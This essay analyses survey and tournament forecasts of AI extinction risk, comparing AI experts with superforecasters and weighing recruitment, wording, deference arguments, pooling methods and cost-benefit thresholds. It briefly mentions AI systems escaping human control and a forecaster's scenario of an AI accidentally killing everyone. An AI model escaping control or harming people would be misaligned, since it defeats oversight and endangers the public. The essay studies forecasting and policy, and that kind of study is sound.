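Some surveys use "catastrophe" for events much smaller than extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. The researchers' account, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, reports that the experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, if developers and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for 2030, but they were estimating the chance that AI would kill more than 800 million people. The two results are compatible because the definitions differ, even though the first figure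 is more than thirty times the second.

### Who took part in the 2022 tournament

FRI found its XPT experts by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and careers, and a third settled disagreements. FRI then offered places to those with the most expertise.

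Many of the 80 experts chosen already had a connection with the subject of existential risk. About 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on it, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9%. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity.

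Critics have suggested that meetup attendance explains the experts' high figure. It may explain some of it, but we can't tell from attendance why someone is worried. Some people become worried because their friends are, some go to meetups because they were already worried, and others worry because they have read more about AI safety than most machine-learning researchers have. An official would want to discount the first kind of worry and perhaps give extra weight to the last. The low attendance among superforecasters is also ambiguous, since it might mean that they were free of the group's prejudices or that they had missed its arguments.

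A simple calculation shows how much meetup attendance could matter. Suppose the AI specialists had attended meetups at the same rate as the other experts, so that 12 of the 29 who forecast extinction had been to one. In the most extreme case, all 12 gave answers above the group's median. Removing them would leave 17 people, whose median would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers instead of the fifteenth-lowest. To close the gap with the superforecasters, nine of the 29 would need to have put the risk at 0.38% or less, and at least three did. The effect could therefore be large, but it could remove the whole gap only if a sizeable minority of the AI experts were sceptical and nearly all the meetup-goers were not. The AI specialists may have attended more often than the nuclear and climate specialists, which would leave more room for the effect.

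The reported dropout rates were 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, which is another reason to doubt that the experts were typical. One reader of the results suggested that joining a long forecasting tournament is natural for a superforecaster but strange for a scientist, so the experts who signed up and stayed would be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. Nobody has tested this with a personality questionnaire.

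In both groups, the people who answered the survey after the tournament had a lower median estimate than their full group. This is some evidence against the idea that unusual openness both kept people in the tournament and made them worry more, because those who stayed to the end should then have given higher figures than the rest. Openness may still have affected who applied.

There are also doubts about the superforecasters. One participant said he wasn't a superforecaster but believed FRI had counted him as one. Others remembered careless answers, such as giving the same event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One forecaster apparently predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. These are a few people's recollections, and a handful of absurd forecasts usually doesn't change a median much. Still, the recollections suggest that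 the label "superforecaster", like the label "expert", covered people of varying skill and commitment.

Reviewers for The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked for the tournament report to include more statistical measures and more formal inference, meaning calculations of how much the results might have differed with another sample. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to compare the report with the version published in a journal. The comparison suggested that Karger and colleagues had acted on some comments but not on several major ones, including the request for more inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude might be mistaken.

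How FRI recruited participants matters most for the AI experts, because there were only 29 of them. If they had been a random sample of AI experts, the median for all AI experts would lie between the tenth-lowest and twentieth-lowest of their answers about 94% of the time. That range includes more than a third of the group, whose members disagreed widely. The superforecasters' median is more reliable because it comes from 88 answers. But the experts were not a random sample, and no statistical test can correct for how FRI recruited them.

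### Percentages, odds and examples

FRI also asked members of the public to estimate the risk of human extinction in two ways. When people answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, their median was 1 in 15 million, or about 0.000007%. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

The two versions differed in both the answer format and the accompanying examples, so it is unclear which change mattered. People usually see percentages used for elections or the weather, where most values are between 5% and 95%, and long odds used for lotteries. They might therefore infer from the format alone what sort of number is appropriate. Or they may have picked a figure near the examples, which psychologists call anchoring. One reader proposed separating the two explanations by showing some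 people everyday examples as odds and others rare examples as percentages.

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison among superforecasters or AI experts. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the XPT's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and the superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even one-seventh of it, measured on a logarithmic scale (where each tenfold change counts as one step), would change an estimate by a factor of about seven.

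Both groups' median forecasts for AI extinction by 2030 were far below 1%, so neither group can have felt that a percentage had to lie between 1 and 99. Asking for percentages could still have had a subtler effect, since someone unsure whether the risk by 2100 is 0.1% or 3% may choose whichever looks more natural.

FRI also gave participants background material for the AI question that listed seven figures from earlier forecasts and surveys. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One reader thought the list had kept the experts' estimates close to 5% and that the superforecasters had been better at resisting it. A participant who put extinction risk at 22% had the opposite impression. He suspected that worried people saw the highest figures on the list, about 10%, as the extreme position and did not want to seem crazier than that. If he was right, the list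 lowered some of the experts' estimates.

Another participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's method, which splits the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. He suspected that this method tends to produce answers of around 5% whatever the truth is, because people who are unsure about a step choose a figure near 50%. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, while six at 30% each give 0.07%. Someone who becomes modestly more optimistic about each step can therefore move from above the experts' median to below the superforecasters'.

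The public's answers depend just as much on whether the question offers words or numbers. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports a poll of 2,100 American adults, conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. In it, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The middle respondent thought the risk moderate, a word few people would use for a chance of 1 in 15 million. The poll took place in the days after the head of Anthropic called for slower development, which may have raised the figures. Yet in LEAP, a few months earlier, the public had been much less worried than the experts about the possibility of an AI accident killing 50 people. LEAP's public panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, and FRI reweights it to match the American population. An official could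 describe the public as either more or less alarmed than the experts, depending on which survey he cites.

### A question about other people's answers

Even careful researchers can misreport what they asked. LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, but FRI had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. FRI asked this way because a panel vote gives a definite result against which it can later score the predictions.

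titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates the questions that the report had run together. A scenario can be the closest of three matches without having come true, so the probability that it will be the best match is higher than the probability that it will happen. And a predicted share of votes is not a probability at all. Imagine one panellist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and another who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%. The first thinks a majority for the rapid scenario is impossible and the second thinks it is quite likely. In the same way, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

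FRI accepted the criticism and changed the wording of its report. But the original question was long, and titotal thinks many panellists probably misread it and gave ordinary probabilities anyway. If so, the new wording describes the question correctly but misdescribes what some panellists meant by their answers.

Because of this correction, an official shouldn't calculate the overall risk of catastrophe from LEAP's forecasts for each scenario. The experts put that risk at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Combining these figures with one for moderate progress would require the probability of each scenario, but the 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are predicted vote shares. The official should use the 5% that the experts gave when FRI asked them directly for the overall risk.

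### How much of the eightfold gap these effects could explain

The change between the XPT and LEAP gives a rough measure of how much the choice of experts matters. For AI catastrophe by 2100, the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' estimates fell from 5.6 to 2.1, a factor of about 2.7. If a broader choice of experts had reduced the eightfold gap on extinction by the same factor, the gap would have been about threefold. On a multiplicative scale, that would remove about half of the disagreement, because two threefold gaps multiply to roughly ninefold.

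The estimate assumes that choosing different experts caused the whole reduction. But four years had passed, and LEAP is a survey, without the XPT's months of team discussion. Fast progress in AI should have made most people more worried, while new interest from governments might have made them less worried, as it did for some of the concerned participants in FRI's 2023 study. Over the same four years, the superforecasters' median for 2100 barely changed, so recruitment is the likelier explanation for the experts' lower figure. However, the gap on extinction was larger to begin with, and nobody has shown that it would shrink in proportion.

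Both groups answered the same questions in the same format, so wording could explain part of the remaining threefold gap only if it affected them differently. If answering in percentages made everyone's estimates ten times too high, the true medians would be 0.3% and 0.038%, and the gap would still be eightfold. If it doubled the experts' estimates and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the true gap would be fourfold. That difference in sensitivity is modest compared with the effect on the public's estimates, so it is quite possible, but no one has measured it.

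A fair guess is that recruitment and wording together account for a factor of two to four in the roughly eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%, leaving a real disagreement of two to four times. They probably don't explain the whole gap, since the groups still differed by a factor of two when FRI asked a much larger and more varied panel about a milder outcome. The figures are less certain than the ratio between them, because an error shared by both groups would make both figures too high or too low without changing the ratio.

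## Arguments for deferring to one group, to neither, or to a combination

Recruitment and wording probably explain only part of the gap between 0.38% and 3%, so an official who wants a single figure still has to decide whom to believe. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice as someone who has no opinions on a subject, or too little confidence in them to judge between two experts who disagree. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, counts policymakers as novices, because even years of contact with a field seldom equip them to settle its technical disputes.

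### Goldman's five tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each side, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice which expert answers objections and which doesn't. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of greater expertise, and warns that a practised debater can look better informed than he is. The two groups do about equally well on this test. In FRI's 2023 study, each side could state the other's arguments fairly well, but each had a weak point in its own case. The sceptics never fully explained why AI would take centuries to go from outperforming people at nearly all mental work to becoming the main force shaping the future. The concerned participants relied on theoretical arguments with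 several steps, and nobody has measured the accuracy of predictions based on such arguments.

Counting the experts on each side can mislead, because some may only be repeating others. Goldman shows this with probabilities. If an expert, X, believes a claim, H, her opinion should multiply a novice's odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with her, the novice should multiply the odds again by

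P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y would follow X whether or not H was true, Y's agreement is equally likely in both cases and adds no evidence for H. Suppose each expert is three times as likely to believe H when it is true than when it is false. Two independent experts who believe H then multiply its odds by nine, but a guru with a hundred obedient followers multiplies them only by three. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but thinks that Goldman's general principle is false and that his proof makes an illegitimate assumption.

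The office learns little from the larger number of superforecasters who answered the extinction question (88, against 29 AI experts), because FRI decided how many of each to recruit. Opinions within each group also depend on one another. In the 2023 study, participants on both sides would have treated a change of mind among their peers as important evidence. Roussos cites a similar problem with expert panels that discuss a question in rounds, in which participants who know each other's identities often move towards the views of the supposed leaders instead of the best-argued ones.

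Credentials also give little help in choosing between the groups. Goldman treats a qualification as a form of agreement, since the people who award it confirm that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers in the field approve of someone's work in it. No established discipline certifies people in estimating extinction risk. The title of superforecaster is unusual because the Good Judgment Project awarded it for accuracy, but this means it provides the same evidence as a track record.

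In discussing experts' interests, Goldman describes a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations and 5% of those paid for by drug companies. AI experts have interests too. A safety researcher's career depends on other people taking the danger seriously, and an industry researcher's depends on people accepting the product. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 study argued that safety researchers also gain a sense of great importance from being right, while superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. This is a reason to prefer the superforecasters, but only a modest one, because some people went into safety research after concluding that the risk was high, so their interest came from their belief.

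Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can say today whether it is correct, but anyone there on the day will be able to. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions successfully can infer that this person knows something, without understanding how. The office won't be able to check extinction forecasts in time, so it has to look at records on other subjects. The superforecasters have the better record on world politics, and the AI experts made smaller errors on AI benchmarks.

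To choose between those records, the office must decide whether extinction by AI is more like a political crisis or a benchmark result, which requires some opinion about AI. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the people who testify. Goldman chose to assess the people because a novice is badly placed to assess the issue. For extinction risk from AI, the office can't assess either the issue or the people without assessing the other to some extent.

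### More information or better judgement

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what information implies. If a friend watched a match you missed, you can adopt her opinion about who won. If she is a better statistician than you but hasn't seen your data, you should first show her the data. In Hall's terms, you should adopt the probability she would give if she had all your evidence.

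The AI experts seem to be database experts, who know more about the subject, and the superforecasters seem to be analyst experts, who are better at weighing evidence. The XPT brought the two groups together so that the AI experts could share what they knew. If they had shared all of it, they would have lost their advantage, and the office should follow the group that is better at weighing evidence. This is probably the best theoretical argument for using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

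This argument depends on two conditions, the first of which is that the information was actually conveyed. Facts and published results are easy to put in a comment thread, but a sense of how quickly a technology is improving may not be. For example, in remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, recalls thinking in 2022 that the most general AI systems had gone from matching under 1% of human cognition to about 10% in a decade. He couldn't support this impression with solid evidence, so he had little reason to expect other superforecasters to adopt it.

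The argument also depends on superforecasters being good at weighing the evidence on AI extinction, which consists largely of long arguments. They earned their title on questions where they could often start from how frequently similar things had happened. FRI would like to find out whether people who trust such long arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't. Until someone finds out, the office can't assume that people with good judgement about elections also have good judgement about these arguments.

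### The case for the superforecasters

The usual argument for deferring to the superforecasters has three premises: they have a record of accuracy, their skill carries over to unprecedented events, and nobody selected them for their opinions about AI.

The evidence that superforecasters are accurate is strong but limited. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Both groups' estimates of AI extinction risk are far below that range. On the XPT questions with known answers, the superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts.

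The second premise is much harder to support. Where past data exist, superforecasters use them sensibly, but so do experts. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100 at about 0.004%. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that they also gave similar answers on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. From the historical rate, he calculates about a 20% chance of a natural pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. He considers both groups' answers, roughly 4% and 8%, reasonable given modern medicine. The groups disagree mostly on questions without such data, where superforecasters haven't shown an advantage.

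An ordinary track record could also hide a tendency to greatly overestimate very unlikely events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster had the better Brier score. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

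These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation suggests that about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand independent questions would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling the error "empirically undetectable", because a large tournament about rare events could detect it. But nobody has run one, so the superforecasters' skill at rare events remains unproven.

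The third premise is broadly true. The Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters for their accuracy on unrelated subjects, and they were much less likely than the XPT's experts to have attended effective altruist meetups. Narayanan and Kapoor still suspect that superforecasters lean towards alarm, because people who worry about existential risk are more inclined to take up forecasting. But McCluskey saw a tendency among them to dismiss AI as hype. Choosing people without regard to their opinions about AI can also mean ignoring how much they know about it.

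The reader who commented on the 2023 study went further, arguing that most long, complicated arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, so when one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence that it is wrong too. This is partly convincing, because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the question and hardly changed their minds. But the superforecasters of 2022 were also too slow to accept that AI was improving quickly, and the worried people were right about that. The superforecasters' refusal to be persuaded is therefore evidence against the argument that AI threatens extinction, but weaker evidence than it would be if they had a good record on AI.

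### The case for the AI experts

Expertise may matter more in AI than in world politics. Most people who follow the news understand roughly how governments behave, and they can compare new events with many past elections and wars. In 2022, few people outside the field had even a rough understanding of how language models behaved or where they might fail. AI experts also predicted progress less badly than the superforecasters did. Supporters of the experts conclude that the estimates of people who understand how AI works should carry more weight when past frequencies are of little use.

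The argument that experts better understand the mechanism has a weakness, because many AI specialists know how to build the systems but have never studied the argument that these systems could escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor also found almost no quantitative models in the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed. One participant's scenario was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kill everyone by accident. This could happen, but a background in machine learning does little to show how likely it is. Superforecasters usually start from past cases, and the lack of them here doesn't mean that experts have a better starting point.

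The experts' better forecasts of AI progress can't explain much of the gap either. Karger reports that the experts expected an advanced AI system, which the XPT defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. If both groups assumed the same yearly risk of extinction, starting when such a system arrived, the experts would count 54 years of risk before 2100 and the superforecasters 40. The experts' estimate would then be about 1.35 times as high as the superforecasters', but it was actually about eight times as high. The calculation is crude, since some forecasters may have expected no such system this century, but most of the disagreement must be about what happens after advanced AI arrives.

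What happens then depends partly on whether developers can control their systems, which safety researchers can reasonably claim to know more about. It also depends on whether armies would hand over weapons, whether an engineered disease could reach every isolated community, and whether governments would act together in time. AI experts have no special skill in these last three questions. Military historians and epidemiologists have more, and superforecasters have at least been tested on how governments behave.

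The office could defer to each group on the part of the question it knows best. It could multiply the AI experts' 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by the superforecasters' implied chance, about 18%, that such a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which gives about 2%. Using the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe and the experts' implied 25% for extinction following it gives about 0.5%. The result therefore depends mainly on whose forecast of catastrophe the office uses, and that forecast already combines judgments about computer science, biology, war and politics. The XPT's questions didn't separate these subjects enough for an official to assign each one to the right people.

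Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, and that the experts may be biased towards seeing danger. Before the tournament, he had thought that experts might overstate all small risks, but the two groups' nearly identical answers on asteroids persuaded him otherwise. However, experts who exaggerate unknown risks could still get the asteroid question right, because they can look up astronomers' published estimates.

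### The case for using neither

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on either group's estimate. A state that restricts people owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, particularly if the restriction burdens some more than others. A ban on openly releasing powerful AI models, for example, would most burden the people and companies who would have used them. An official who relies on a probability therefore has to explain where it came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

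- **Past cases.** A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on the drivers it chooses. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will react to it.
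- **Personal judgement.** A forecaster who can't point to data or theory can only ask people to trust her record, and no record covers events like this.

The XPT results give this argument considerable support. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The second figure is 48 times the first, a far wider gap than the one between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. An office that defers to the experts as a group is therefore adopting a number that many of them would reject. The superforecasters also disagreed with one another, with a quarter giving 1% or more and the lowest quarter giving figures too close to zero to read off a graph.

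Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are weaker. They give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the social rewards for sounding worried. They leave out reasons for underestimating it because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make the true risk any lower. They also think trained forecasters do better than domain experts, so anyone who must use one group's figure should use the superforecasters'. But few studies compare the two directly, and the best of them found little difference.

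Several people have defended the use of probabilities. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who used to work for FRI, argues that officials already make forecasts in words when they call a risk "negligible", and that a number makes the forecast clear enough to challenge. Nuclear escalation, like AI extinction, lacks good precedents, yet governments have to form a view of it. The reply's example is a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The crowd's forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers and magazines were still arguing that an invasion was unlikely. Russia invaded on 24 February.

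The Ukraine example shows that numbers can be useful for unusual events, but forecasters had troop movements to watch and an answer within weeks. A slip in the same reply better illustrates the value of numbers. The reply describes a hypothetical sceptic who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a major AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise her estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make her "more worried".

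Aryeh Englander made a different objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Englander asks how they can be confident of that if forecasts of this risk are too unreliable to use. He agrees that governments should favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but he wants them to check that the same policies would also help if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they aren't asking anyone to give up a freedom based on their forecast. But if that forecast is wrong, a decision not to restrict AI also exposes people to a risk.

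Karger compares forecasts of extinction risk with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. He says policymakers already argue about AI as if the risk were large enough to matter but seldom state how large they think it is. The comparison is useful for tracking opinion over time but less so for deciding whom to trust, because economists learn every year whose inflation forecasts were right, and there is no similar check on forecasts of extinction.

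Another reader of the essay pointed out that both groups' figures depend on guesses about what companies and governments will do. An astronomer can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and the office can then decide whether to try. AI has no clear "no precautions" case to start from, because making a product do what its owner wants is part of ordinary development. If a superforecaster gives a low figure because she expects governments to respond, and a government relaxes because of that figure, her expectation will prove wrong.

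The objections show that neither figure is a measurement and that an office can't justify a costly restriction with either one. They don't show that the office can do without a probability, since doing nothing also depends on an opinion about the risk. None of the replies refutes the demand for reasons, and Karger largely agrees with it. He told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and that American intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts even when these were accurate. This was partly because decision-makers wanted explanations, which pure deference can't provide.

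### Combining 0.38% and 3%

An office that trusts neither group completely may want to average them. The arithmetic mean of the two figures is 1.69%.

Taking the geometric mean of the two groups' odds, which is equivalent to averaging their log odds, gives a probability of about 1.07%. The odds are 0.00381 for the superforecasters and 0.0309 for the experts, and the square root of their product is 0.0109.

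The two methods differ more when one figure is very low. If the superforecasters' median had been one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 1.5%, half of the experts' 3%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.02%. With the arithmetic mean, then, one group's confidence that the risk is tiny can't remove the office's reason for concern. Using the geometric mean requires treating tiny probabilities as informative, and Karger's remark that nobody knows how to elicit such probabilities is a reason for caution about it.

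Bates disagrees in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, arguing that means are misleading when estimates differ by several powers of ten, because a few high values dominate them. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3%. In the online discussion of the paper, he accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for simple means. The choice depends largely on what the office wants the figure for. It should avoid letting a few high estimates dominate if it wants to describe where most opinion lies, but it needs the mean to calculate expected deaths, because most of those deaths come from the possibility that the high estimates are right.

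The next table shows several ways of combining the two medians, and what the office would have to believe to justify each one.

| Method | Result | What the office has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 1.69% | One group is right, and each is equally likely to be |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 1.07% | The groups are wrong by similar factors in opposite directions |
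| Arithmetic mean, weighted by head count | 1.03% | Every forecaster deserves equal trust |
| Geometric mean of odds, weighted by head count | 0.64% | The same, with errors that are factors |
| Independent evidence, starting from 0.1% | 10.5% | Each group has separate evidence that the risk is above 0.1% |
| Independent evidence, starting from 10% | 0.11% | Each group has separate evidence that the risk is below 10% |

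The head-count rows replace each person's forecast with their group's median, for 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. If FRI had recruited 88 experts and 29 superforecasters instead, the same two methods would give 2.35% and 1.81%, without any new evidence about AI. The median of all 117 individual forecasts also depends on how many people were recruited from each group. Because three-quarters of them were superforecasters, the quartiles that Narayanan and Kapoor report place that median between 0.38% and 1%.

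The last two rows show why the office can't assume that the answer lies between the two figures. If it would have put the risk at 0.1% before hearing from either group, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both reasons to raise that estimate. If the groups had independent evidence, the effects would multiply, and the combined estimate would be higher than either group's. If the office started from 10%, both figures would be reasons to lower its estimate, and the combined estimate would be lower than either group's. In reality the groups had read much of the same material and spent months sharing the rest, so multiplying greatly exaggerates the effect. But some of the effect would remain if each group knew anything the other didn't.

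Roussos reviews the philosophical arguments for different ways of pooling opinions and concludes that many don't apply to real policy decisions. He cautiously recommends linear pooling, which takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates. He also shows that any pooling method relies on value judgements, which officials may not notice because they are hidden in the choice of scoring rule.

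Suppose, for example, that the office weights the two groups in inverse proportion to their Brier scores on the XPT's four AI outcomes, which were about 1.17 for the experts and 1.64 for the superforecasters. The experts get 58% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 1.9%. Using the likelihood ratios, which correspond to the logarithmic score, gave between 2.3% and almost 3%. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster much more severely than the Brier score does for nearly ruling out something that then happens. An office that chooses it is therefore treating false reassurance as an especially bad mistake, which may be right for extinction but is a judgment that can't be derived from a formula.

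### How much weight each group has earned

An official body that used only the superforecasters' estimate would be assuming that their skill extends to rare and unprecedented events, which nobody has tested. If it used only the AI experts' estimate, it would be assuming that their expertise extends beyond AI to war, disease and government, and that the way they were recruited did little to raise their median estimate. None of these assumptions is safe enough to justify ignoring either group.

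If the office gives each group at least a quarter of the weight, the arithmetic mean lies between 1.0% and 2.3%, and the geometric mean of odds between 0.6% and 1.8%. These ranges cover only disagreement about whom to trust, not any error that both groups share. They also rest on forecasts from 2022, before the superforecasters came to expect faster progress and before FRI surveyed a broader panel of experts.

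Within this range, the weights matter more than the type of average. Raising the experts' weight from a quarter to three-quarters more than doubles the result under either method, while switching methods changes it by less than a factor of two. An office that publishes a pooled figure should therefore also publish the weights and its reasons for them, because anyone who disagrees with the figure will probably disagree with the weights.

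## Whether the choice changes an official decision

An official body needs to choose between the two groups only when a measure is worth its cost at the domain experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Any other measure is worth its cost at both estimates or at neither, so the body can decide on it without settling how much weight each group deserves.

### One measure, two figures

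Suppose a measure would remove one hundredth of the risk of AI extinction by 2100. The office could value it in the way governments value safer roads, using the value of a statistical life. This is what a large group of people would together pay for small reductions in risk that should, on average, prevent one death among them. Take an illustrative $10 million per life, count only the 340 million residents of the United States, and ignore when the deaths would happen. The benefit is then

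risk × share removed × number of people × value of a life

On the superforecasters' figure, the measure saves 12,920 lives on average, worth about $129 billion. On the AI experts' figure, it saves 102,000, worth about $1.02 trillion.

The measure is worth its cost under both estimates if it costs less than $129 billion, and under neither if it costs more than $1.02 trillion. The choice of estimate changes the decision only between those amounts, which are about 0.5% and 3.8% of the roughly $27 trillion the American economy produced in 2023. Few research programmes cost that much, but a rule that slowed growth across the economy easily could.

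The band looks different if the office counts only the risk up to an earlier date.

| Value of removing one hundredth of the risk | Superforecasters' figure | AI experts' figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | $34 million | $6.8 billion | 200 |
| By 2050 | $10 billion | $374 billion | 37 |
| By 2100 | $129 billion | $1.02 trillion | 8 |

The band for 2050 is narrower in dollars than the band for 2100, but much wider as a ratio. A $50 billion measure passes on both groups' figures if the office looks ahead to 2100, but only on the experts' figure if it looks only to 2050. More of the moderately priced measures therefore depend on which group's estimate the office uses when its planning horizon is short.

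### What the example leaves out

Governments usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. This lowers the superforecasters' sum more than the experts', because a larger share of the superforecasters' risk falls after 2050. A rough test places all the risk before 2050 in 2040 and the rest in 2075. A discount rate of 3% a year then reduces the superforecasters' sum to about $35 billion and the experts' to about $399 billion, and a rate of 7% reduces them to about $8 billion and $169 billion. The ratio grows from eightfold to more than elevenfold at 3% and about twentyfold at 7%.

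The example also assumes that the office knows what the measure will achieve. But one official might expect it to remove a hundredth of the risk and another a thousandth, a larger disagreement than the one between the two groups. An official who accepts the experts' 3% but expects the smaller effect would value the measure at $102 billion, less than a colleague who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% but expects the larger effect. Views about the risk and about the measure's effect may also be linked, since someone who thinks the risk is high because nobody knows how to control advanced AI may doubt that a modest programme would help much.

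The sums are also too low because they leave out people in other countries and future generations. Counting everyone alive, at the same value per life, would multiply both sums by about 24. Counting a hundred future generations of Americans as well as the present one would raise them to about $13 trillion and $103 trillion. The choice of estimate would still affect decisions on proposals costing between the two sums, but most real proposals would cost far less than the lower one.

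Finally, the example leaves out disasters with survivors. In FRI's 2026 panel, the median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.4% among superforecasters and 5% among experts. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of Americans, removing one hundredth of the risk would be worth about $82 billion using the superforecasters' median and $170 billion using the experts'. The choice between the two groups therefore affects a much narrower range of spending decisions if an office can base them on catastrophe instead of extinction.

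### Spending against several catastrophes

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of calculation to a real list of proposals for reducing the risk that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI kills at least 5 billion people. The proposals include vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

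If such a catastrophe killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, an average American would have a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at once and receives the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if the government counted only the benefit to them.

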